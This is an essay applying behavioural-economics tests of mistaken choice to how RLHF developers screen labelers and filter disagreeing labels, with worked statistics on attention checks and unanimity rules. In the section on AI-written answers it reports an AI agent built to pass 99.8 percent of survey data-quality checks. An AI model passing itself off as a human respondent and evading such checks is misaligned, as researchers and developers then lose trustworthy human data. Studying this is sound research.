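Inattention does not explain the errors well either. Subjects spent longer on the tables they got wrong than on those they got right, 90 seconds versus 69 in the risk-free tasks and 65 versus 45 in the lotteries. Making the bonus depend on a correct table reduced errors in the lottery tables from 13 to 9 percent, but it barely changed what people chose.

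Subjects filled in 11 percent of the lottery tables wrongly, and removing the choices that followed wrong tables made both disputed patterns slightly stronger. Subjects took the certain payment in 75 percent of choices after a correct table and 67 percent after a wrong one. By this test, neither pattern comes from misunderstanding. But the test's miss rate in the risk-free tasks casts doubt on that result, and so does a rough check on the lotteries. In 6 percent of the cases where a subject faced both versions of a lottery, the subject took the gamble when the certain payment was a dollar above the gamble's average payoff and refused it when the payment was a dollar below. The table test caught only a quarter of these reversals.

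### Confidence ratings

After each choice, subjects rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. In the risk-free tasks, confident subjects were more often right, with a correlation of 0.25.

In the lotteries, subjects felt more confident when they took the safer option, and the correlation was 0.30 when that option was a certain payment. An economist who excluded every choice with a confidence rating below 50 would remove 11 percent of the lottery choices. Subjects took the safer option in 43 percent of those choices and in 78 percent of the rest. Excluding the low-rated choices would therefore make people look more averse to risk, and the economist would conclude that a willingness to gamble was the error.

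To find out what low confidence meant, Bernheim and colleagues gave 600 new subjects ten tasks and then asked about the ones they had felt least confident in. The subjects rated eight possible reasons for their doubt on a scale from 1 to 7. Each reason came with a definition and a story about a man who cannot decide which of two social events to attend. Before rating the reasons, the subjects took a short quiz on telling them apart, and 83 percent got at least three of the four questions right.

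Four of the reasons imply that a person thinks she may have chosen badly. She may not have understood the options, may have misapplied her own criteria, may not have thought carefully about what she wanted, or may have used a shortcut that let her down. For the lotteries, such a reason received the top rating in only 22 percent of cases. In 87 percent, the top rating went to one of the other four, which do not imply a bad choice:

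- The subject could not know what the chosen option would pay. This alone came top in 50 percent of cases.
- She saw more than one right way to think about what she wanted.
- She did not know how she would feel about an outcome once it happened.
- She found the options almost equally good.

The two shares add up to more than 100 percent because a subject could give several reasons the same top rating, and such ties count in both groups. In the risk-free tasks, reasons that imply a bad choice got the top rating in 52 percent of cases. Subjects therefore expressed different kinds of doubt in two similar-looking tasks, even though they were asked the same question.

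Enke and Graeber (2026) dispute this reading in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*. They study cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether she has made her own best decision. They argue that "you can't be sure what you will receive" is ambiguous. A subject might be reporting the risk in the lottery, which has nothing to do with the quality of her decision, or she might mean that the risk made it hard to decide.

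Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 subjects and added a question that separated these meanings. The unknowable payment was again the top reason in 49 percent of cases. In 74 percent of those cases, subjects said that the risk had made the decision itself uncertain. Enke and Graeber also reanalyzed a large set of repeated lottery choices and found that people contradicted themselves more often when a lottery's payments were more spread out. They add that the eight reasons left out a natural one, that the person found it hard to work out which option she preferred.

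One result in the March version of the paper counts partly against Enke and Graeber's suggestion. If the mere presence of a lottery made the decision hard, subjects should have given this reason about as often whichever option they took. Bernheim and colleagues estimate that, when one option was a certain payment, subjects doubted their choice mainly for this reason in 50 percent of the cases where they took the lottery and in 26 percent of those where they took the certain payment. Still, 26 percent is a lot for people who knew exactly what they would get. Some of them probably meant what Enke and Graeber suggest, so the 87 percent is best read as an upper estimate.

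This dispute matters less for exclusion than it might seem. Enke and Graeber say that the literature never proposed certainty ratings as a general detector of mistakes, though they concede that their own earlier work was sometimes imprecise about this. They claim that low certainty goes with decisions that respond weakly to the facts. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in 93 percent of 30 experiments on topics from saving to forecasting. Bernheim and colleagues found it in the risk-free tasks but found the reverse in the lotteries, where the least confident participants reacted most to a change in the certain payment.

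The wording of the question made some difference. Enke and his coauthors ask how certain people are that an option is their best decision given their preferences. With that wording, reasons implying a bad choice ranked top for 38 percent of the doubtful lottery choices, up from 22 percent, but other reasons still ranked top for 81 percent. High confidence doesn't prove that a choice is good either, because people often hold misconceptions confidently.

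### Parallel tasks

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) did much to make the parallel-task test prominent. Oprea asked people to value lotteries and also guaranteed payments that he had broken up to look like lotteries. In one pair, the lottery offers a 10 percent chance of $25, and its riskless mirror pays 10 percent of $25 for sure. The familiar anomalies appeared in both, often with equal strength. Oprea concluded that much of the behavior economists had attributed to attitudes toward risk comes from the difficulty of the problem.

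Bernheim and colleagues first reproduced this kind of match between lottery and risk-free choices. When subjects filled in the tables only after making all their choices, they took the certain payment in 76 percent of the lottery choices and its counterpart in 64 percent of the risk-free ones. The common ratio effect was 17 percentage points in the lotteries and 14 in the risk-free tasks. An economist relying on this test would classify both patterns as mistakes, but the confidence test suggests the opposite.

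But a match could also arise because subjects mistook the risk-free tasks for lotteries and applied their ordinary attitudes to risk. The error would then lie only in the risk-free tasks. So Bernheim and colleagues made the absence of risk harder to overlook. In one experiment, they told subjects in a red box that the task involved no risk. Another experiment followed Oprea's design more closely and used the same display for both kinds of task, with and without such a reminder. In the table, a share of 50 percent and an effect of 0 would mean that the pattern is absent.

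| Condition | Safer option, lotteries | Safer option, risk-free | Common ratio effect, lotteries | Common ratio effect, risk-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 64% | 17 points | 14 points |
| Tables before each choice | 74% | 55% | 15 points | 6 points |
| Reminder in a red box | 77% | 56% | 14 points | 8 points |
| Same display, no reminder | 78% | 60% | 14 points | 4 points |
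| Same display, reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 points | 2 points |

The patterns stayed strong in the lotteries and shrank in the risk-free tasks, and the tables show why. In the 12 percent of risk-free tasks where a subject's own table described at least one option as risky, subjects took the "safer" option 71 percent of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 points. In the other risk-free tasks, they took it 53 percent of the time and showed an effect of 4 points.

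Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) had already raised a similar objection to Oprea's data. In a comment on his paper, they found that the match came from the 75 percent of his subjects who had made an error on the comprehension questions. Oprea (2025) answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that this result depended on looking at the median, and that the anomalies in the riskless tasks persist at the mean among subjects without errors.

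In the experiment with the shared display, subjects who made no error on the comprehension questions took the "safer" option in 49 percent of the risk-free tasks and showed no common ratio effect there. In the lotteries they took the certain payment 81 percent of the time, more often than subjects who had made errors did. Oprea's point about medians does not apply to these averages, though Bernheim and colleagues asked people to choose between options, not to value them.

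In the same experiment, reminding subjects that there was no risk removed the pattern in their errors, but they still chose the smaller sum 27 percent of the time. The order of the tasks also mattered, and the table above counts only choices from the first half of the session. Subjects who did the risk-free tasks first and the lotteries second took the certain payment only 66 percent of the time, and their common ratio effect almost vanished. Bernheim and colleagues suggest fatigue or contamination between the tasks. That fits the error rate in the risk-free tasks, which was 29 percent when they came first and 50 percent when they came second. But practice in calculating may also have changed how some people saw the lotteries, and an economist who thinks the patterns are mistakes would call that learning.

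As far as the data show, the remaining match between the two tasks had causes that do not discredit the lottery choices. Some subjects distrusted their arithmetic and avoided the option that required it. Others may have used their feelings about risk as a shortcut to avoid the calculation. Either behavior would produce errors in the risk-free tasks without implying any in the lotteries. In the experiment with the red box, 82 percent of subjects said they had calculated in the risk-free tasks but only 48 percent in the lotteries, so many people were probably solving the two in different ways.

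### From lotteries to labels

Each of the three tests resembles something a developer can do with labelers. Bernheim and colleagues studied choices about small sums of money and do not discuss labeling, so applying their results to labelers is an inference, and the numbers may differ for judgments of text.

For human feedback, the counterpart of the understanding check is a comprehension question about the responses. Suppose a labeler compares two answers about a child's dose of a medicine. Before she picks one, the developer could ask her which dose each answer recommends. If she gets this wrong, her pick is a poor guide to which answer is better. An attention check, a question that tests whether she is reading, gives weaker evidence because it isn't about the responses she is judging. The timing data from the tables suggest that discarding unusually fast work would also miss many misunderstandings.

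The experiments also suggest that asking subjects to fill in the tables before they choose may do more good than excluding mistaken choices. Subjects who filled in the tables beforehand chose wrongly in 11 percent of the risk-free tasks, compared with 24 percent for those who filled them in after all their choices. Excluding the choices with a wrong table would reduce the error rate to about 3.5 percent, but it would discard 23 percent of the data. A quiz at the start of the job probably helps less. Subjects who erred on the introductory questions about the risk-free tasks were corrected, but they still made errors in 42 percent of those tables, compared with 13 percent for the others.

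The economists' reason for ignoring the 17 percent carries over only in part. A developer combines many labels, and a label that is right 65 percent of the time still contains some information. If labelers err independently, the best way to combine their votes on a pair gives each vote the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the chance that the labeler is right. With the accuracies from the risk-free tasks, a vote that passed the check would get a weight of about 3.5 and a flagged vote about 0.6. Five or six flagged votes would then equal one that passed, which is an argument for counting them lightly instead of deleting them. But the formula requires independent errors, and subjects who mistook the risk-free tasks for lotteries tended to err in the same direction. If labelers share a misreading, adding up their votes reinforces it.

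Certainty ratings in reward learning correspond to the economists' confidence test. Labelers may report how sure they are, or how much better one response is. A low rating can mean that the labeler didn't follow a response, which is a reason to distrust the label. It can also mean that the two responses are about equally good, that she can't tell what the user wanted, or that nobody could verify a claim in the response she chose. If a developer drops the doubtful labels on close pairs, the confident labels that remain may push the responses' Bradley–Terry scores too far apart.

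Labelers may also feel less sure about one kind of response than another, as people did about the lotteries. If they feel less sure whenever they pick the more unusual answer, filtering out uncertain choices will tilt the reward model toward conventional answers. Bernheim and colleagues suggest using the ratings more narrowly, by asking why a person feels unsure and considering excluding the choice if she says she may have misunderstood the options. A labeling form could ask the same question.

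Gold questions, tasks whose right answer the developer fixes in advance, correspond to the economists' risk-free tasks. When a labeler fails them, the developer infers that the labeler's other labels are unreliable too, although those have no fixed answer. Economists similarly use mistakes on the risk-free tasks to infer mistakes in choices about lotteries, but they rely on a pattern across many people rather than one person's answers.

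Bernheim and colleagues compared each subject's choices in a lottery and in its risk-free version. The correlation between choosing the larger sum in the risk-free version and the larger average in the lottery was 0.15, and 0.08 among subjects who filled in the tables before choosing. Taking the larger average is not the right answer in a lottery, so these figures don't measure how well one task predicts errors in the other. But they do show that people who handled a problem well in one form often chose differently in a form that looked almost the same.

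Gold questions are probably more informative when they require the same skill as the labels they are used to check. A labeler who cannot spot an error in a sum may still judge well which of two condolence letters is kinder. She may also fail a gold question because she misunderstands its format. Many subjects failed the risk-free tasks this way, by taking them for lotteries. Asking her how she understood the question would help to distinguish a misunderstanding from a lack of skill.

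## How do developers screen labelers, and what does a failed check show?

When a subject in the lottery experiments filled in a table wrongly, Bernheim and colleagues could set aside that one choice and keep her others. Developers more often exclude the person. They turn away candidates who fail an entry test and may dismiss labelers who do badly later. Survey researchers commonly drop every answer from someone who fails a check. Both groups are guessing from a few answers how reliable a person's other answers are, and the accuracy of that guess depends on what the check measured.

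### Entry tests and supervision

OpenAI's researchers at first left most of the checking to a contractor, the data company Scale AI. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers picked the best of four outputs from a language model. Scale gave them quality-control questions, sometimes compared their answers with a few gold labels from the researchers, and discarded the data of people who did badly. On summaries, labelers still agreed with researchers only 38 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent. Researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Labelers often gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought average, and OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that this affected the quality of the trained models.

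For the next project OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour, and supervised them closely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the procedure. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, had a few labelers do the same, and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions. New labelers then completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a common pool, so the researchers could compare labelers, show them cases of disagreement, and fire the lowest performers.

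One step resembles an economist's understanding check. Before comparing two summaries, each labeler wrote down what she took them to mean, without having seen the original post. OpenAI did this to reveal ambiguous wording, but the notes also recorded what she had understood. In a later project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second labeler often reviewed the first one's work in detail, and the first could respond, for example by explaining that she had seen the supposed error and judged it differently.

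OpenAI used a more formal entry test for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company picked about 40 contractors. The researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and about how to rank responses. They also graded candidates' answers to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. They looked for about 75 percent agreement and a score of 6 on the answers. Because the candidates' self-assessments were subjective, the researchers made the final selection by judgment.

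Anthropic screened labelers more loosely for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Most of the labels came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers identified the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 percent of the data and read samples of their conversations with the models, assuming that people who write well and hold interesting conversations would also judge responses well. They invited the best to continue and banned a few whose data was very poor. They chose not to filter people by agreement, hoping that varied data would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set. They did leave out comparisons in which labelers rated the strength of their preference at the weakest setting.

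Meta set exact pass marks for *Llama 2* (2023), its family of openly released models. Candidates took four tests:

- A timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing, with a pass mark of 90 percent on the first part.
- A test of 42 questions, many on sensitive topics, in which a candidate had to match Meta's criteria on 80 percent of the answers.
- A test of 31 questions that asked her to grade and rank responses. She passed if she agreed with the team on more than 26.
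- A writing test, in which she answered at least six of 18 prompts and needed an average mark above 4.

Content managers then reviewed the submitted work. They corrected small mistakes themselves, and when they rejected an answer, they wrote feedback on how to improve it.

### What the agreement rates measure

Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons and agreed with the labelers about 63 percent of the time, which they called poor compared with OpenAI's results. But the published rates measure agreement between different groups of people, and on different questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), labelers agreed with each other more often when asked about helpfulness and safety separately than when asked for one overall preference.

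| Source | Who agreed with whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers and labelers, best of four summaries | 38% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers and labelers, two summaries | 77% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other, two summaries | 73% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers and labelers, two responses | About 63% |
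| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers who passed the entry test, with each other | 72.6% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers who took no entry test, with each other | 77.3% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Labelers with each other, one overall question | 61.7% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Labelers with each other, helpfulness only | 69.0% |
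| *Safe RLHF* | Labelers with each other, safety only | 66.5% |

Surprisingly, the unscreened InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other slightly more than the screened ones did. OpenAI hired the unscreened group from the same vendors to see whether the models would also please people who had not produced the training data. The result shows that people can agree well without a screening test, but not that screening lowered agreement. OpenAI did not set up the comparison to test that, and the screening test selected people who agreed with the researchers rather than with each other.

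Agreement converts into accuracy only under strong assumptions. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and two people each find it with probability $p$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

An agreement rate of 73 percent then implies that each labeler is right about 84 percent of the time, and a rate of 63 percent implies about 76 percent. If some comparisons have no right answer, labelers err less often than these figures imply.

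OpenAI's researchers describe a Reddit post from the summarization project in which a woman said she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary mentioned her worries about the dress and her bridal party but attributed to her a doubt she had not expressed. The other was accurate but left out most of her worries. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. If a developer used this pair as a gold question, three or four of the seven labelers would fail, depending on which summary the developer preferred.

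Gold questions on such material need careful selection. If OpenAI had used one researcher's picks in the summary comparisons as the gold answers, another researcher would have gotten 27 percent of them wrong. At that rate, the second researcher would have had about a 5 percent chance of passing Meta's test, which required 27 correct answers out of 31. Meta collected answers from several team members before it set the test, which would have shown where the team disagreed. Discussion also helps, since agreement among OpenAI's researchers rose to about 95 percent on cases they had talked over.

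Labels can still be useful for training when labelers often disagree with researchers. Anthropic pretrained its reward models on other preference data, then fine-tuned them on the labelers' choices. The largest of these models agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did. The pretraining may explain part of this, but individual mistakes also partly cancel out when a model learns from tens of thousands of comparisons.

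### What projects have disclosed since

Some recent projects still publish their screening tests. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, recruited people with a degree and an approval rating above 99 percent on Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies. Each candidate had to judge at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Someone guessing would pass about 1 percent of the time, and someone who judges four in five such pairs correctly would pass 38 percent of the time. A test like this keeps out people who guess but gives little information about how well the others judge close pairs.

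For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, developers chose labelers from 70 applicants. In a pilot round, candidates rated and ranked 100 samples that already had gold labels. They then received individual reports and discussed their errors in groups. The developers applied their threshold for agreement with expert labels only after this feedback, so a candidate who had misread the guidelines could correct the misunderstanding and stay.

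Meta described its labeler entry tests for Llama 2, but *Decoding Alignment*, a 2025 survey of what developers disclose, found nothing in Meta's follow-up work about how it selects labelers. The survey also questions whether the Llama 2 tests applied to the people who supplied preference labels. They probably did, since Meta describes the tests as covering its different data collection tasks, and one test asked candidates to rank responses.

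### Attention checks

Survey researchers have long used simpler checks that test only whether a person is reading. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) gives examples from several datasets: one survey told people to mark "strongly agree", another had them type the number 1 into two blanks, and a third asked whether they agreed that they were not reading the questions. Other checks repeat an earlier question or present an absurd claim, such as that the person speaks every language in the world fluently. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) used these last two kinds and kept only 307 of 339 people, even though everyone recruited had an approval rate of at least 98 percent.

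Researchers differ in how they treat a failed check. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) automatically screened out anyone who failed any attention or bot check, and also excluded people who took longer than 48 minutes or submitted duplicate answers. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) kept two people who had missed one of three checks, because their other answers were coherent and complete.

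An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelers are inattentive. A check catches 80 percent of them and wrongly fails 5 percent of the other 900. It removes 80 inattentive people and 45 attentive ones, so 36 percent of those removed were attentive. In general, if a share $q$ of labelers is inattentive, and the check fails a share $c$ of them and a share $f$ of the rest, then the attentive share among those removed is

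$$\frac{(1-q)f}{qc + (1-q)f}.$$

With the same check and only 2 percent inattentive labelers, the share rises to 75 percent. A check that works well on a careless group can therefore do mostly harm in a careful one. Using several checks can help or hurt, depending on how many failures lead to removal. If the results of the checks are independent of each other, the numbers are:

| Rule | Inattentive removed (of 100) | Attentive removed (of 900) | Attentive share of those removed |
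|---|---|---|---|
| One check, failed | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Three checks, any failed | 99 | 128 | 56% |
| Three checks, two or more failed | 90 | 7 | 7% |

Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because a person may fail every check for the same reason, which need not be inattention. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman reports that apparent bots in survey data were people in other countries who spoke little English and answered surveys for money. They had misrepresented themselves, so a survey of Americans should exclude them. But an honest labeler with imperfect English could fail the same checks while reading as carefully as she can.

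If some groups fail more often, dropping the people who fail also changes the makeup of the remaining pool. Suppose 180 of the 900 attentive labelers are not native speakers and 15 percent of them fail, while only 2.5 percent of the other 720 do. The check still wrongly removes 45 people, but 27 of them are non-native speakers, so the non-native share of attentive labelers falls from 20 percent to about 18 percent. That shift is small, but it would matter more on questions about politeness or tone, where the two groups might judge differently.

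Attentive people can disagree a great deal. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people recruited on Prolific rated AI responses in a study that included attention checks. Agreement between each person's ratings and the average of the others' was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the researchers reviewed disagreements between people and an AI judge, they tended to side with the AI. They suggested that people lacked knowledge of the subject or time for each task, problems that an attention check would not detect.

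### Answers written by AI

Attention checks rely on people who aren't reading giving the wrong answer, which is less likely if they can hand the question to a chatbot. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8 percent of data-quality checks over 6,000 trials.

Researchers disagree about how many people use such tools. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and others overstate their case and conflate separate risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far. Employees of Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, co-wrote both papers. Litman's finding also suggests that some of the contamination attributed to AI is ordinary fraud.

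Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured AI use in a survey about drones that 250 people took in summer 2025. They recorded keystrokes and flagged anyone who admitted using AI or repeatedly copied and pasted in a suspicious way. They flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk, although both groups had approval rates above 98 percent. Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI.

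The survey also had a comprehension question, which current chatbots answered correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them. Yet only 67.4 percent of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 90.9 percent of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. The percentages correspond to 15 failures among 46 suspected users and 14 among 153 others, so the question missed two thirds of the suspected users, and almost half of those who failed it were not suspected. Most of the suspected users were also on Mechanical Turk, so their lower score may reflect careless work on that site more than AI use.

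Restrictions on AI use had mixed results. On Prolific, asking workers not to use AI brought suspected use to zero. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4 percent of responses were nearly useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Rejecting work done too quickly would not have caught the suspected AI users, because they tended to take longer than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

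These were survey answers, but a labeler could just as easily paste two responses into a chatbot and click the one it recommends. Her label would not be a mistaken choice in Bernheim's sense, because she never judged the responses. The developer can drop it simply because he asked for a human judgment and didn't get one.

But AI use doesn't always replace judgment. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a set of reward models, let labelers consult search engines and leading AI models while they compared responses, and discarded pairs of responses that a labeler could not choose between. Asking a chatbot whether a medicine dose is safe may help a labeler understand the two responses better. A keystroke filter could not tell her apart from someone who copied the chatbot's verdict.

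### Removing people or removing labels

Dismissing a labeler also removes the labels she made with care. Suppose each of the 1,000 hypothetical labelers judged 200 pairs, and that the inattentive ones skipped the reading for 60 percent of their pairs and the attentive ones for 3 percent. Removing the 125 people who failed the single check deletes 25,000 labels, and in about 61 percent of these the labeler had read the responses. It deletes only 57 percent of the 17,400 labels made without reading the responses, and most of those that remain come from attentive people who passed.

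OpenAI's researchers report that filtering the data in their summarization project generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still better to include than to omit, which counts against Anthropic's exclusion of weak preferences. Leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either. That filter should have done well, because OpenAI selected its reward models using only high-confidence labels, which were expected to match the researchers' own choices 80 percent of the time. But OpenAI had already tested these labelers and was firing the worst of them, so the result shows only that further filtering did not help, and a project might still need entry tests.

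Developers can also deal with unreliable labels by collecting more labels on the same pair. When OpenAI took the majority pick of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent. It would have reached about 81 percent if the labelers had disagreed with the researchers independently and equally often on every pair. The shortfall suggests that labelers tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs, either because those pairs were hard or because the labelers shared a view that the researchers did not. OpenAI usually collected only one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

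In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent labelers from existing feedback data. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that inconsistent answers often reflect no real opinion and that developers train on noise. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in one direction, so averaging would not cancel it out.

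An economist who follows Bernheim would want more evidence before accepting the new verdicts. Inconsistent answers alone don't show that a labeler misunderstood the question. A thoughtful person may waver on hard prompts, and dropping her would leave the decision to people with firmer views. The size of the change is a reason to report verdicts with and without these labelers and to ask some of them what they thought the question meant.

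### Which failures count as evidence of a mistake?

When a labeler fails a check, a developer may conclude that the labeler did not read this item, rarely reads items, or disagrees with the researchers. Bernheim's definition of a mistake supports these conclusions to very different degrees.

The case for excluding a label is strongest when the labeler did not read the item she judged, which is a characterization failure. To test for a reversal as well, the developer can ask her to read both responses and choose again. If she switches, her first label was a mistake; otherwise, the developer can use the label. Failing to follow an instruction to mark "strongly agree" twenty pairs earlier doesn't show that she left this pair unread or that she would change her choice.

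The conclusion that a labeler rarely reads applies to a whole class of her choices, and Bernheim allows an economist to exclude such a class on good evidence. Several failed checks spread over a shift would give a developer grounds to exclude the labels from that shift. A single failed check is much weaker evidence, since more than a third of the people who failed the one check in the example were attentive.

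A researcher's disagreement with a label is not, by itself, evidence that the label is mistaken. A researcher who discards a label for this reason is like the analyst who prefers pears and overrules Norma's taste for apples. A wrong answer to a gold question about a sum or a date can be evidence of a mistake, because it may show that the labeler misunderstood something. So can an answer showing that she misread the instructions and, say, ranked responses by length instead of accuracy.

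Developers may still have good reasons to prefer labelers who agree with them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three views of what labelers are for, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. Under the extension view, labelers apply the developer's judgment to more cases than the developer could handle alone, so a labeler who keeps departing from it is not doing the job. Under the evidence view, a disagreement may show that the researcher is wrong. The paper places Anthropic's 2022 project under this view because the researchers let labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Under the authority view, labelers have authority of their own, so disagreeing with the developer is not a failure.

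Meta's entry tests for Llama 2 labelers checked both whether candidates understood its guidelines and whether their judgments matched its policy on sensitive topics. A developer could separate the two by asking a candidate to explain what the guideline requires before she ranks the responses. If she explains it wrongly, the developer can teach her the guideline and test her again. If she explains it correctly but still ranks the responses differently from the developer, the developer may decline to hire her, but has no evidence that she made a mistake.

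## What is lost when labels without agreement are dropped?

When several labelers judge the same pair of responses, a developer can choose which labels to discard by comparing them with one another, without asking what any labeler understood. An agreement filter is a rule that drops a label or a whole pair because labelers disagree. A majority vote keeps the pair but drops the minority's labels. A unanimity rule keeps only pairs on which every labeler picked the same response. If labelers also grade how much better one response is, a spread rule can drop the grades furthest from the rest, or the whole pair if the grades are too far apart.

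A wrong answer to a comprehension question is evidence about what a labeler understood, but a minority label shows only that she disagreed with the other labelers. Whether dropping her label does harm depends on why she disagreed.

### Spread rules in practice

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip company NVIDIA filtered a dataset in which at least three labelers scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. If the scores differed by more than 2 points, two more labelers scored the response. The researchers then kept the three closest scores. If even these differed by more than 2 points, they removed the sample, which eliminated about 10 percent of samples. Together with earlier reviews and the removal of labelers who often disagreed with others, this filtering excluded about half of all ratings. The researchers chose the 2-point limit as a compromise,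 because labelers can differ out of personal preference as well as misunderstanding.

For the companion dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*) had labelers compare two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They again kept the three closest labels, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped 10 percent of the pairs because the labels were too spread out and 22 percent because the average rounded to zero. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement), rose from 0.489 in the raw labels to 0.878 after all the exclusions.

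*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later dataset of more than 40,000 pairs, filtered with the same spread rule, and reports a kappa of 0.890. The filter accounts for part of the agreement in these final figures, because removing people who disagree raises agreement whether or not they were wrong. The paper's reason for the rule is that a large disagreement suggests either an overly subjective task or labelers who missed something important. Only the second would count as a mistake for Bernheim, and the spread of the labels does not show which one applies.

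The rule can also drop pairs with mild disagreement while keeping pairs with strong disagreement. If three labelers give −1, −1 and 1, their average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped. If five labelers give −2, −2, 2, 2 and 3, the three closest labels are 2, 2 and 3, and their average rounds to 2. The dataset then records a clear preference for the second response, although two of the five labelers clearly preferred the first.

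Disagreement is better evidence of error when labelers have an explicit standard. Two careful people have fewer legitimate reasons to differ when they apply the same clear criterion than when they are asked which answer is more helpful. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a small group of PhD students judged each sample against its own written criterion. The developers first removed 23 percent of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, then another 15 percent because the labelers could not agree.

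### Three labelers and one pair

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer response A to response B, and 40 percent prefer B. A developer asks three people, drawn at random, and keeps the pair only if they are unanimous. The share of panels that survive is

$$0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.216 + 0.064 = 0.28.$$

Of these, $0.216/0.28$, or 77 percent, favor A. The Bradley–Terry gap that fits the full population is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The gap that fits the surviving panels is $\ln(0.216/0.064) \approx 1.22$, exactly three times as large. In general, if a share $p$ of people prefer A and the developer requires $n$ labelers to be unanimous, the gap becomes

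$$\ln\frac{p^n}{(1-p)^n} = n \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With five labelers, the gap would be five times as large, and only 9 percent of the panels would remain. If training on the reward reached its exact optimum with a penalty weight of 1, a gap of 0.41 would multiply the language model's odds of giving A over B by 1.5, and a gap of 1.22 by 3.4.

Majority voting widens the gap too, though less:

| Share who prefer A | Gap, all labels | Gap, majority of three | Gap, unanimous three | Panels that are unanimous |
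|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 28% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.69 | 3.30 | 44% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 6.59 | 73% |

The unanimity rule also changes which pairs are in the data. If half the pairs divide people 60 to 40 and the other half 90 to 10, the 60-to-40 pairs make up only 28 percent of those that remain. The reward model is then trained on fewer contested questions, and the remaining labels on those questions make opinion look less divided than it is.

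If B contains an error that each labeler has a 60 percent chance of noticing, filtering raises the share of correct labels from 60 to 77 percent. But if 40 percent of people simply like B better, filtering instead makes a 60 percent majority look like a 77 percent one.

Even when a question has a right answer, a two-to-one vote is weak evidence about it. If each labeler is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that the two are right and the one is wrong, given that the panel split, is

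$$\frac{p^2(1-p)}{p^2(1-p) + (1-p)^2 p} = p.$$

When three labelers split two to one, the majority is no more likely to be right than a single labeler. If each labeler is right 60 percent of the time, the dissenter is right in 40 percent of the splits, but a majority vote always discards her label.

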